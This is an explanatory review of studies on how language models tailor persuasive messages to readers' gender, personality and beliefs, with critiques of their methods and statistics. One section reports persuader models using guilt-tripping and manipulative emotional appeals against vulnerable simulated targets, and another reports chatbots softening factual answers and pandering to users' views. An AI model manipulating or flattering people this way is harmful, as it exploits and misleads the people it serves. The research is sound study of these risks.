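Pauli and colleagues used human annotators to check their model judge. They thought scoring 19 categories for 300 pairs would be too demanding, so they asked only two questions about each pair. For messages, they asked which text sounded "warmer, more emotional, more caring in tone or more focused on togetherness" and which sounded "more practical, more direct, or more focused on facts, achievements or goals". Annotators could also answer that the two were the same, though the instructions discouraged this unless they saw no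 difference at all.

Seven volunteers who did not know the hypothesis annotated the 150 pairs of messages, with two annotations per pair. For the arguments, 11 paid workers from the recruitment site Prolific annotated 140 pairs, with three annotations per pair. The researchers randomly chose which text appeared first. Overall, the annotators' answers to both questions leaned in the same direction as the judge's scores, by a statistically significant margin.

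They agreed much less about individual pairs. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They call agreement low and report a range of "0.09 to 20.2", but the second number must be a misprint because alpha cannot exceed 1.

There can be a real overall trend even when annotators often disagree. If they call the woman's message warmer in 60% of 150 pairs, that is only slightly better than chance for any one pair, but the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so 60% is clearly distinguishable from 50%. The annotations can therefore support a claim about a model's messages in general without showing that a particular message is warmer than its partner.

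The two questions also combine qualities that a message can have separately. The boiler message is more emotional than the one about bills but hardly warmer or more caring, so an annotator would have to decide which word in the question mattered most. The answers support a broad contrast between warm and practical language, but they do not test the judge's scores for scarcity, authority, social proof or other categories outside that contrast.

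### What the checks on the judge rule out

When the two texts in pairs written by Llama 3.3 were swapped, GPT-4o's scores for the 19 categories stayed consistent 75.2% of the time for messages and 80.9% for arguments. In up to a quarter of cases, the score depended partly on which text came first. Averaging the two orders reduces this error, but individual scores are still less reliable than averages across pairs.

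Pauli and colleagues next replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from a different company, and had it judge the same replies from Llama 3.3. They compared the two judges' lists of 19 category averages using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank their items. The correlation was 0.852 for messages and 0.814 for arguments, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be a peculiarity of GPT-4o. The two judges could still share a bias. Both were trained on large amounts of human writing, and if both associate women with warmth, their ratings could contain the same error.

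Gendered words might trigger such a bias. A judge could score "As a woman, you understand" as warm because of the word "woman". The researchers therefore replaced gendered words by hand with neutral ones and ran GPT-4o again. The new averages correlated with the old ones at 0.991 for messages and 0.987 for arguments.

This test could hardly have failed for messages, because most of them stayed the same. Only 11% of those for women and 13% of those for men contained a gendered word. The result for arguments means more, because 98% of those for women and 73% of those for men contained one. It shows that the ranking of the categories does not depend on words like "woman" and "man". A judge could still guess the audience from other clues, such as the mention of reproductive rights in Llama 3.3's argument to women for lowering the voting age.

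A high correlation is also a poor guide to the size of an effect. If removing gendered words had halved every average, the ranking of the categories would have stayed the same and Spearman's correlation would have been 1. This problem appeared in another of the paper's checks, in which the researchers had GPT-5 mini write messages in 15 languages besides English and compared GPT-4o's scores for the originals with its scores for English translations. For Vietnamese, the correlation was 0.92, but the total gap G_T differed by 52%. Reporting G_T before and after the removal of gendered words would have shown whether those words made the gap larger.

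A more direct test would give the judge many pairs of arguments, identical except that one is addressed to women and the other to men. Neither version is warmer, so if the judge scored the women's versions as warmer on average, the average difference in scores would measure the judge's bias.

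## Stating the audience's gender

When a prompt gives the reader's gender, language models tend to write more warmly to women and more directly to men. Pauli and colleagues found this pattern in personal messages from all 13 models they tested, and in political arguments from the 10 models that did not refuse too many requests. Texts for women tended to score higher on pathos, liking, communal language, relationship goals, politeness and affection, while texts for men tended to score higher on logos, agentic language, directness and the goal of getting something done.

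The average differences are small. On the judge's scale, a score of 1 means one text has "slightly more" of a category than the other. For Llama 3.3, the largest averages were roughly 0.2 for messages and 0.6 for arguments. An average of 0.2 could mean that one in five of the women's messages was slightly more affectionate than its partner and the rest were no different. Few recipients would notice this in a single message.

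The arguments may have differed more because their prompts asked the model to target a female or male audience, while the prompts for messages only mentioned "my female coworker" or similar. Arguments also give the model more room to choose different reasons for different readers, as some of Llama 3.3's most characteristic words show.

| Llama 3.3's texts | Word | Uses in texts for women | Uses in texts for men |
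|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | dear | 12 | 1 |
| | wonderful | 12 | 3 |
| | hey | 16 | 32 |
| | bro | 0 | 7 |
| Arguments | family | 62 | 32 |
| | child | 31 | 4 |
| | equality | 25 | 5 |
| | freedom | 14 | 35 |
| | innovation | 2 | 27 |

The wording of the messages mostly affects their tone. In the arguments, the wording points to different reasons for the same policy. Arguments written for women mention families and children more, while those for men mention freedom and innovation more.

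### Differences between models

The models' total gaps across all 19 categories ranged from about 2 to about 4 for messages. GPT-5's gap was significantly larger than that of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, so a newer model does not necessarily treat women and men more alike. The researchers found no significant correlation between a model's average text length and its gap, although longer texts leave more room for differences.

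Some of GPT-5's larger gap may also come from random variation, which inflates the total more for a model whose replies vary more.

The ranking of the models also depends on the task. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1 70B had the three largest gaps for arguments, but all three were in the lower half for messages. Calling one model more biased than another based on a single kind of text would therefore be misleading. The newest models in the experiment date from August 2025, so the figures may not apply to later models.

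### One model in 16 languages

Pauli and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini write the messages in 15 languages besides English. The requests stayed in English, with an instruction to answer in the other language. The differences went in the same direction across languages but varied in size. The gap was significantly larger in Chinese than in every other language except English, and it was smallest in Vietnamese.

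The researchers then tested whether the gap was larger in the languages of less equal countries. They matched each of the 15 languages to a country where most people speak it natively and where most of its native speakers live, such as Danish to Denmark and Khmer to Cambodia. They compared the gaps with the countries' positions on the United Nations' Gender Inequality Index and found no correlation.

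This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With 15 languages, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate one. The English prompts may also have brought the same associations into every language. Translating the prompts would help test this, but the researchers avoided it because translation could introduce other differences. Some of the gaps are uncertain too, especially the Vietnamese one, which changed a lot when the judge scored translations.

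### Climate messages

*Who Gets Which Message?* covers one subject and counts words instead of using a model judge. Its 1,320 context-rich messages argue for fossil fuels or clean energy, and half are written for women and half for men. The table shows the average scores for modal certainty, which runs from −1 to 1, and for the Persuasion Bias Index.

| Model | Certainty, women | Certainty, men | Index, women | Index, men | Is the index gap significant? |
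|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.56 | yes |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.12 | yes |
| Mistral Large | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 | no |

Certainty was higher for men in all three models. The difference is about as large as if one message in eight had moved from −1 to 0. Islam made 12 comparisons between women and men, covering the index and its three components in each model, so one or two could look significant by chance. The three certainty results and the index gap for GPT-4o remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, but the index gap for Llama 3.3 does not.

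The other two components do not show that models generally write more assertively to men. Agency was significantly higher in GPT-4o's messages for men, but slightly higher in the other two models' messages for women. All three models used slightly more commands in messages for women, and the difference was significant for Mistral Large.

The finding about certainty also depends on counting "can" as a hedge, even in slogans such as "Together, we can". If the models used more of these slogans for women, the slogans could partly explain both the lower certainty that Islam found and the communal language that Pauli and colleagues found.

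Islam also scored messages about two of the 11 themes with a program that estimates how strongly a text expresses each of 27 emotions, or none. Of the 168 comparisons between messages for women and messages for men across the three models, about eight should be significant by chance. Islam found 25 significant differences. Some are large. When Llama 3.3 wrote about future generations, the average score for caring was 0.31 for women and 0.15 for men. Others are too small to matter, such as Llama 3.3's scores for grief in messages supporting climate policy, which were 0.0008 for women and 0.0006 for men.

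The results for age are less consistent. All three models wrote less formally to people aged 18 to 24 than to older groups. On the Persuasion Bias Index, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored highest in messages for people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral Large in messages for people over 65. These scores do not fit well with Islam's conclusion that messages for younger people are more assertive and less hedged. For instance, Llama 3.3 hedged slightly more for the youngest group than for the oldest.

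### The claim that context widens the gap

Islam claims that context amplifies the differences between messages for women and messages for men. This remains untested for persuasive style, because each model wrote only 16 minimal messages and Islam did not score them for persuasive style.

The context-rich results can be used to estimate how many messages the minimal-prompt comparison would need. With 220 context-rich messages per gender, GPT-4o's index gap was 0.23, with a standard error of 0.07. With eight messages per gender and the same spread of scores, the standard error would be about 0.38, larger than the gap. Running each of the 16 minimal prompts 28 times would make the estimates from the two conditions about equally precise.

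Islam compared vocabulary in the minimal messages, using nine categories of words such as "agentic" and "communal". An odds ratio above 1 means that a category makes up a larger share of the counted words in messages for men than in those for women. The ratio for agentic words was 4.03 in GPT-4o and 4.20 in Mistral Large. These ratios suggest a wide gap even without context, but they could come from only a few words. Because Islam added 1 to every count to avoid dividing by zero, three agentic words in the messages for men and none in those for women would give a ratio of about 4.

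The ratios for communal words were 1.14, 0.43 and 1.12, so only Llama 3.3 used relatively more of them for women. Calculating the same nine ratios for the context-rich messages would allow a fairer comparison and require no new text.

### Slogans and adverts

Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans about finance for 17 groups defined by gender, marital status, age, income or education. They compared these with slogans for people in general, a control that both Pauli and colleagues and Islam left out, and sorted the key words into themes such as empowerment and product benefits. Slogans for women were among the more distinctive, as were those for younger people and people with lower incomes or less education.

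This suggests that a model's usual style may already be closer to the versions it writes for some groups than for others. Kantharuban and colleagues found something similar for race. When White users stated their race, the chatbots' recommendations stayed close to those for users who had not mentioned race, while other users' recommendations shifted. Llama 3.3's political arguments may show the same asymmetry, since they use "woman" 248 times when the audience is female and "man" only 132 times when it is male. But without arguments written for an unspecified audience, we can't tell whether those for men are closer to the model's usual ones.

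Tailored texts can also differ very little. For *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had three models write adverts for newspaper articles, including one about a difficult trek in Corsica. The models tailored each advert by changing how it addressed the reader, adding themes associated with the reader's group, or emphasising parts of the article that might interest that group.

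The adverts that addressed women and men directly both told them to "conquer Europe's toughest trek". Those that emphasised parts of the article both began "Escape the mental grind". The clearest contrast was in the adverts with added themes, which promised women "resilience and empowerment" and told men to "Test your limits". The researchers selected the highest-scoring adverts from different models, so these few examples can't show how large the difference usually is. But empowerment was also a theme in Llama 3.3's political arguments, which used "empower" 35 times for women and four times for men.

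### Stereotype or adaptation

A defender of these differences could say that if women on average prefer warmer requests, a warmer message is a reasonable guess when the prompt includes no other information about the reader. A critic could reply that such guesses rely on stereotypes, and that some of them assign people to traditional roles, as when Llama 3.3 produced text based on the assumption that women understand household budgeting.

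Pauli and colleagues cite research on gendered language to support their claim of stereotyping. Part of that research concerns how women and men are taught to speak, whereas the models' texts are written for them to read. A woman who writes warmly to her coworkers may still prefer to receive a short, direct request. The research therefore shows that the models' pattern resembles a familiar stereotype, but not whether readers would like texts that follow it.

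One proposal is to ask whether the user requested the adaptation, a rule that *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) uses to test models that respond to speech. By this standard, the political arguments and Islam's climate messages count as personalisation because the prompts asked for targeted text. A message to "my female coworker" does not, although the instruction about persuading "different target groups" makes that case less clear.

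Even when the rule allows a model to use the reader's gender, the model may use it badly. A user can ask for an argument aimed at women and receive one full of clichés. Ambilduke and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing gender personalisation only on questions with a definite answer, such as whether to recommend a men's or a women's razor. A request to persuade a woman to swap shifts has no such answer.

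Among the eight speech models they tested, those that adapted better to gender when asked also tended to stereotype more when nobody had asked. Making a model more responsive to gender could therefore increase both behaviours.

Neither Pauli and colleagues nor Islam measured readers' reactions, so their studies can't show whether the adaptation suits its readers. El Fraihi and colleagues came closer by showing about 200 women and 200 men four versions of the advert for the trek. In each group, 42% found the version for a general audience the most appealing, more than chose any single tailored version. But there were three tailored versions to choose from, and together they were chosen by about half of each group. Each group saw only the adverts written for its own gender, so the survey can't show whether either would have preferred the other's.

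A better test would show both versions of a message to both groups, after removing words such as "sir" that reveal the intended reader. The table gives invented average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Possible result | Women, warm version | Women, direct version | Men, warm version | Men, direct version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group prefers its own version | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Both groups prefer the warm version | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
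| Neither group has a preference | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Only the first result would support the claim that the models adapt to real differences, because only there do women prefer the warm version more than men do. Women's preference minus men's is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8 in the first row and zero in the other two. In the second row, the models would be giving men the less appealing message. An experiment that tested only women could not distinguish the first two rows, because women's preference for warmth would be the same in both.

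Even a real difference between averages may be a poor guide to individuals' preferences. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men prefer the warm version. A model that writes warmly to every woman and directly to every man would be right 55% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

Kantharuban and colleagues found an extreme example of treating a group as too uniform. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that contained only 7.8% of the cities' Black residents. Even if these users wanted the model to consider their race, its selection was very narrow.

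A researcher could also run a test without readers by adding the same preference to both versions of a prompt, such as "my female coworker, who likes people to get to the point", with "male" replacing "female" in the other version. If the model were using gender only as a substitute for missing information, the gap between the two responses should shrink when the prompt includes this preference. If it still wrote more warmly to the woman, it would be giving weight to a stereotype despite having better information about her.

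## Stating the audience's personality and trait level

When a prompt describes the reader as highly neurotic, some language models use slightly more anxiety-related words than when it describes the reader as low in neuroticism. The most detailed evidence comes from a 600-prompt experiment by Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, which tested 19 models from 2024 or earlier. A few of the models also used more achievement-related words for conscientious readers, but the expected changes for extraversion and agreeableness did not appear.

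### Which part of the prompt drives which words

The researchers matched 13 LIWC categories to the five traits. Achievement and analytical thinking each belong to two traits, which makes 15 links to test.

| Trait | Categories expected to respond | Categories that passed the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | anxiety, anger, sadness, negative emotion | anxiety, negative emotion |
| Openness | cognitive processes, varied vocabulary, analytical thinking, achievement | cognitive processes, varied vocabulary |
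| Conscientiousness | achievement, drives, analytical thinking | achievement |
| Extraversion | social behaviour, references to people | none |
| Agreeableness | positive emotion, interpersonal conflict | none |

The first stage used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. A tree sorts the replies into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the trait neuroticism?" and "Is the level high?", and predicts each group's average score. For each model and category, the researchers trained a forest of 100 trees to predict the score from the reader's gender, the trait, its level and the kind of argument. They did not include the disputed question as an input, so differences between topics counted as noise.

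They then used Shapley values to measure how much each part of the prompt contributed to a prediction. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. It reveals the parts of the prompt one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each part changes the prediction. Suppose a forest predicts 1.0% anxiety words with no information about the prompt, 1.4% given only that the trait is neuroticism, 1.3% given only that the argument should be emotional, and 2.1% given both.

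| Invented example | Credit to "neuroticism" | Credit to "emotional" |
|---|---|---|
| Trait revealed first | 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4 | 2.1 − 1.4 = 0.7 |
| Kind of argument revealed first | 2.1 − 1.3 = 0.8 | 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | **0.6** | **0.5** |

The two values add up to 1.1, the full rise from 1.0 to 2.1. The method therefore also divides the part of the rise that occurs only when both words are in the prompt.

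A model counted as having learned a link if the expected trait had the highest importance for that category. Five links held in at least 30% of the 19 models (six or more) and went on to the second stage. No link held in every model, and the best model learned only seven of the 15 links.

Seven of the 15 links may not be much better than chance. If the ranking compared only the five traits, an irrelevant trait would come first about one time in five. A model that ignored personality would show about three links by luck, and the best of 19 such models would typically show six. Two or three of the 15 links would also pass the 30% threshold. The paper doesn't make clear whether a trait also had to outrank gender, trait level and the kind of argument, which would make a lucky match less likely.

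The ranking also doesn't depend on the direction of a change, so a model that used fewer achievement words for conscientious readers could get the same credit as one that used more. This matters for the paper's claim that Anthropic's models excel at adapting to openness, because the main change for openness was the opposite of what the researchers expected.

The missing results for extraversion may be due more to the measure than to the models. LIWC's social categories include words such as "you" and "we", which appear in almost any message addressed to someone. A model could appeal to a sociable reader by mentioning what their friends think and barely change the count of social words.

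### High against low

For the five remaining links, the researchers ran a regression in each model:

category score = β₀ + β₁ × level

Here the level is 0 for "low" and 1 for "high", so β₁ is the average score for high-level readers minus the average for low-level readers. The medium level always coincided with one of the other two, so the paper does not report it. The published figures are averages of β₁ over only the models in which it was statistically significant. The last column of the table shows what the average over all 19 models would be if β₁ averaged zero in the rest.

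| Trait and category | High minus low, percentage points | Significant models | Equivalent to one word in | Average over all 19 if the rest are zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism, anxiety | +0.41 | 9 | 244 | +0.19 |
| Neuroticism, negative emotion | +0.56 | 6 | 179 | +0.18 |
| Conscientiousness, achievement | +0.44 | 5 | 227 | +0.12 |
| Openness, cognitive processes | −1.76 | 2 | 57 | −0.19 |

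The fifth link, between openness and varied vocabulary, was significant in one model and tiny.

The researchers worry that negative language could distress neurotic readers, who tend to react more strongly to it. The average alone gives little support to that worry, because one extra anxiety word in every 244 words is hard to notice in a single message. The increase could still matter if it comes from a few very frightening replies among many ordinary ones, so the spread of scores would be worth publishing.

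The two results for neuroticism also overlap, because LIWC counts every anxiety word as a negative-emotion word. Anger and sadness did not pass the first stage. The researchers suggest that the models avoid anger because their developers train them not to use abusive language.

According to the abstract, "only one model adapts language for neuroticism", but nine models used more anxiety words in the regression. The abstract's claim seems to come from a separate comparison of model families, in which GPT-4 Turbo differed from OpenAI's other models. The regression better shows how common the effect was.

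### How much of this could be chance

If the researchers ran all five regressions in all 19 models, they made 95 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would be significant by chance, or roughly one per link. Links that were significant in nine, six and five models are far above that level. A result in only two models could easily be chance, because a link with no real effect would be significant in two or more models about a quarter of the time. The evidence that models respond to neuroticism and conscientiousness is therefore much stronger than the evidence about openness.

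The sizes of the effects are less certain than their directions. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for the anxiety result, but this describes a typical single model, not the average of nine. A model with that standard error needs a difference of about 0.24 to reach significance, so the average could not include smaller differences.

If the true difference were 0.23 in every model, about nine of the 19 would reach significance through luck, and those nine would average 0.33, more than 40% too high. The published 0.41 is even higher, which suggests that some models respond more strongly than others. But the average over all 19 is probably closer to 0.2 or 0.3 than to 0.4. Publishing all 19 estimates, including the insignificant ones, would show the average without requiring any new replies.

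The openness figure is the most vulnerable to this problem. Its standard error is 0.73, so only a difference of at least about 1.5 points could be significant, and any significant result would have looked large.

### Fewer "thinking" words for open readers

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues expected messages for open readers to contain more words such as "think", "know" and "research". In the two models with a significant result, prompts for highly open readers produced fewer of them. The researchers suggest that the models may not understand how such words help to persuade open people, or that they may have learned to use more intuitive and abstract language, which appeals to people who want to experience the world directly.

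A more ordinary explanation is that the models wrote more cautiously for readers low in openness. Many of the study's sample replies begin with courtesies such as "I understand that you believe", and LIWC's cognition words include hedges. If a model treats a conventional reader as likely to resist a new idea, it may add more of these phrases, which would lower the open reader's score by comparison. Counting hedges separately from words about reasoning would test this. Because the result comes from only two models, the first step should be to check that it appears again in new replies.

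### Adapting to the reader or repeating the label

Naming neuroticism may lead a model to write about anxiety. The word alone cannot explain the difference between the high and low prompts' outputs, because both prompts contain it. But "a high level of neuroticism" might prompt more anxious vocabulary than "a low level" does, even if the model is not adapting to the reader. The experiment did not test this possibility.

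In the reply with the most anxiety words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began by restating its task, which was to appeal to "a highly neurotic male". The reply has about 118 words, so each word makes up about 0.85% of it. If LIWC's anxiety list includes "neurotic", restating the label once would add that much to the reply's share of anxiety words, which is twice the average effect.

Removing such restatements before counting is an easy first check. A stronger test would attach the trait to someone other than the reader. The prompt could mention that the sender has a highly neurotic neighbour, then ask for a message to a reader with no stated personality. If anxiety words rose as much as before, they would be coming from the label itself. If they rose only when the reader had the trait, the model would be using the information about its audience.

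A model can also repeat a trait label without adapting its arguments to it. In one reply, GPT-3.5 introduces arguments against abortion that may persuade "someone with a low level of extraversion", then lists the value of human life, medical advances, ethics, adoption and long-term effects on society. None of these has an obvious connection with being reserved.

Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, described readers without naming traits. They asked GPT-4 to write Chinese-language smartwatch adverts for readers who were either "open to new experiences and artistic" or "down-to-earth and traditional", and told it not to reveal that it knew anything about the reader's personality. Ten psychology students later correctly sorted all eight of the experiment's messages, which also covered conscientiousness and flu vaccination, into high and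 low versions.

The two smartwatch adverts differed in their reasons to buy as well as their vocabulary. The one for open readers presented the watch as an expression of individuality and "a timepiece of art", while the one for traditional readers offered quick access to health data, calls and payments. However, the word "artistic" in the description may have produced "art" in the advert, and there is only one reply for each version. Testing several descriptions of the same trait that share no important words would show whether the change depends on a single adjective.

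### Choosing tactics for a described target

In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model changes its persuasive strategy when it sees a description of its target. One model tried to persuade another, which played the target, in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target had one of five personalities: emotionally sensitive, conflict-averse, gullible, anxious or resilient. The persuader saw the description in only one of the two conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored each conversation for 15 manipulative tactics, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

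The persuaders became more manipulative when given the description, even on ethically neutral requests. On these requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the score for emotional appeals rose from 0.47 to 1.07.

The tactics also varied with the target. When GPT-4o pursued unethical goals and could see the target's description, it scored 1.80 for manipulative emotional appeals to emotionally sensitive targets and 1.12 for resilient ones. It used fewer of these appeals on resilient targets even though it probably had more turns to try them, since a conversation ends when the target agrees.

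These differences go well beyond an extra anxious word, but the models were told to adapt their tactics. The prompt contained a list of strategies, a description of the target, and an instruction to "carefully utilize this information to select your persuasion strategies" to suit the target's weaknesses. The experiment shows that the models can match tactics to a described person when told to, but it doesn't show that they do so whenever a prompt mentions personality.

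The hidden condition had no description for the model to use, so it presumably also left out the instruction inviting the model to exploit weaknesses. That instruction may therefore account for some of the rise. A third condition, with the description but without the instruction, would separate the two effects.

The target's behaviour may also be a cause, since an emotionally sensitive target may reply with worry or guilt, and the persuader can respond to those replies without using the description. Liu and colleagues report the breakdown by personality only for the visible condition. The same breakdown for the hidden condition would show how much GPT-4o adapts from the conversation alone.

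Human annotators confirmed the scores Claude gave as judge in 92.6% of cases, which suggests that the scores are usually reasonable. But the annotators saw Claude's scores first, and people tend to accept an answer they are shown more often than they would reach it themselves.

### Giving the model a whole profile

*Ψ-Bench*, the newest test, covers ten models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Han and colleagues had them argue with simulated clients about disputed opinions, counsel clients with psychological problems, and ask a busy friend for a favour. A language model scored each conversation on nine-point scales, including one for how well the persuader tailored its messages and one for how much the client's position changed.

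When the researchers showed the persuader models the client's profile, the tailoring score rose by an average of 41% and the effect score by 18%. All ten models improved. The researchers had instructed the models to use the profile to make their replies more acceptable to the client, so here too the models adapted because they were told to.

To check that the information itself mattered, the researchers gave two of the models a wrong profile, chosen to be as unlike the client's as possible. The table shows the effect scores.

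| Persuader | Scenario | No profile | Wrong profile | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Debate | 4.81 | 5.17 | 5.87 |
| | Counselling | 5.25 | 5.44 | 5.50 |
| | Everyday request | 3.34 | 3.08 | 4.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | Debate | 3.51 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| | Counselling | 4.53 | 4.52 | 4.69 |
| | Everyday request | 4.12 | 3.02 | 5.09 |

The true profile always did best, and the wrong one made everyday requests less successful, which is good evidence that the models used what the profiles contained. But a wrong profile still gave DeepSeek-v3.2 about a third of the true profile's benefit in debates, and about three-quarters in counselling, where the true profile helped much less. Some of the gain may come simply from telling the model to consider the client. The wrong profiles may also have been partly right, since they scored between 43% and 48% on the researchers' measure of similarity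 to the true ones.

None of this isolates the effect of personality. In debates, personality is one of eight entries in the profile, alongside occupation, hobbies, political views and speaking style. The other scenarios add age, gender, religion and more, for a total of 13 entries. Telling a model that a friend has children may help it more than telling it that she is agreeable. Revealing one entry at a time would show which ones matter.

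The tailoring score also depends on how well the argument matches the profile, which the judge can see. A persuader given the same profile therefore has the details the judge will look for. The scoring guide is meant to reserve high marks for tailoring throughout the argument, but a few well-placed references to a client's hobbies could still raise the score.

The published conversations show more clearly how deep the adaptation can go. In one, GPT-5.1 argues with a client who believes that political protests deepen social division. It first explains that protesters can oppose a policy without condemning everyone who supports it. The client replies that people see angry crowds on the news and that friends feel judged. GPT-5.1 then turns to practical results, such as how protests affect officials and what journalists ask. The client concedes that this "does make more sense" but still thinks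 the protests look divisive.

GPT-5.1 changed its argument substantially in response to an objection. The new argument suited the client, whose profile mentions a preference for practical information, but GPT-5.1 had not seen that profile. The example therefore shows that a model can adapt its reasoning during a conversation, not that stating a trait causes it to do so.

### Persuading without working out the reader

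*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) looked for adaptation to personality in existing conversations, without describing anyone's personality in a prompt. The study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to estimate the target's personality and the kind of appeal. In two sets of conversations, one between people and one written by GPT models, targets who seemed more extraverted tended to receive more emotional appeals.

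This looks like the adaptation to extraversion that was missing from the 2024 experiment, but the causation could also run the other way, since someone who answers an emotional appeal warmly may seem more extraverted. Jaipersaud and colleagues advise caution because their methods disagreed considerably about who was extraverted.

A model may also persuade people without adapting much to them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 tried to persuade people who could act on their own preferences. It succeeded 66% of the time, mainly by giving them a lot of information, while human persuaders succeeded 45% of the time. The same approach had failed in an earlier experiment against a program that needed particular facts and could penalise irrelevant ones. The researchers conclude that o3 did not work out what its targets were missing, and that people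 tolerated this more than the program did.

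## Stating what the audience already believes

Language models often change what they assert when a prompt or conversation reveals what someone believes. There is much less evidence on whether they also change how they argue for the same position. The template in the experiment with 600 prompts doesn't make clear whose belief fills its belief slot, so it is unclear whether the experiment provides such evidence.

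One version of the template that Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues used begins "You want to convince your female interlocutor", gives her a trait, and continues "and answer 'yes' to the question: 'Should the death penalty be allowed?'" It then tells the model to change her mind. Grammatically, "you" answers "yes", so the model should argue for allowing the death penalty. But their 2025 follow-up calls the slot for this answer "initial belief", which makes "yes" the woman's answer and means the model should argue against allowing it.

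| Word in the slot | If it is the advocated position | If it is the reader's initial belief |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | argue for the death penalty, presumably to an opponent | argue against the death penalty, to a supporter |
| "no" | argue against the death penalty, presumably to a supporter | argue for the death penalty, to an opponent |

The baseline prompt in the follow-up begins "You want to convince an interlocutor and answered", which also leaves unclear who answered.

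In both columns, the advocated position changes whenever the reader's belief does, so settling on one reading would not solve the problem. Arguments for executions may mention victims and punishment more, while arguments against them may mention wrongful convictions. A difference between the "yes" and "no" replies could therefore come from the side the model argued for, so researchers can't attribute it to the audience's belief.

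The ambiguity has little effect on the 2024 findings on personality, because they do not use the slot and every trait appears equally often with "yes" and "no". It matters more to anyone who reuses the replies to study belief. Recording which side each reply argues for would at least show how the models interpreted the prompt.

### Holding the position fixed

A clearer prompt would be "Write a message arguing that the death penalty should not be allowed. The reader thinks it should be allowed." Other versions would say that the reader agrees or is undecided, and a control would leave out the reader's view. "Arguing that" works better than "change the reader's mind", which makes no sense for a reader who agrees.

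The experiment should also include the opposite position. The table shows invented percentages of messages that concede a point to the other side.

| The message argues | Reader supports the death penalty | Reader is undecided | Reader opposes the death penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| for the death penalty | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| against the death penalty | 70% | 55% | 40% |

Disagreement raises the rate of concessions by 30 points in each row (50 − 20 and 70 − 40). Averaging the two rows also removes any effect of the description itself. If the words "supports the death penalty" made concessions more common whatever the message argued, they would raise the rate for both a reader who agrees and a reader who disagrees, so the average difference between the two would stay the same.

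The 2024 template would give misleading results for the same model. If the model reads the slot as the reader's belief, the "yes" prompts produce concessions in 70% of messages and the "no" prompts in 50%, a difference of +20 points. If the model reads it as the advocated position, the difference is −20 points. If it takes each reading half the time, the difference is zero. None of these differences measures the 30-point effect of disagreement.

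Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, but had simulated users try to persuade the model. For each of 62 political propositions, they created arguments on both sides from every political orientation. For example, a left-wing user could oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state. The models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. The users' rhetorical style mattered less. However, users who shared a position still gave different reasons for it, so the models may have been responding to those reasons rather than to the users' politics.

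### Changing the claim or changing the argument

Suppose someone asks whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 US presidential election. A model could answer "No", or it could acknowledge the person's concern and then explain that investigations found no evidence of this. The second answer makes the same claim more gently. If the model replied that many may have voted, it would change the claim. An experiment on rhetoric has to distinguish a gentler tone from a changed claim, because a model that concedes part of its position will probably also hedge more.

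*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of change in an audit of ChatGPT and Grok. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 play users with five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left. The simulated users never named their ideology, but they tried to persuade the chatbot of their views on immigration, election integrity and vaccines. At the end of each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot a fixed set of factual questions.

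ChatGPT answered the question about illegal immigrants voting with a plain "no" in roughly 60–70% of conversations with the most conservative users, compared with over 85% for centrist and liberal users. The softer answers typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence, so the difference seems to be mostly in how ChatGPT presented the claim. Its answers hardly varied on the main cause of global warming or on whether vaccines do more harm than good.

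However, when the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100, the chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, which is a change in the claim itself, even if a small one.

According to *AI Pandering*, the chatbots also converged toward users' initial viewpoints in 60–90% of conversations. This figure may overstate how often they capitulated, because some of the assigned views are easy to accept. One simulated conservative user believed that elections should be "secure, transparent, and trusted by both parties", which a chatbot can endorse without conceding anything. The simulated user also decided when the chatbot had agreed, and ended the conversation with a codeword.

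The audit can't show that the users' beliefs alone caused the differences. Conservative users had usually given ChatGPT reasons to distrust elections before it answered the question about voting, and it may have been responding to those reasons. Stating the belief in one sentence, with no argument, would separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the arguments.

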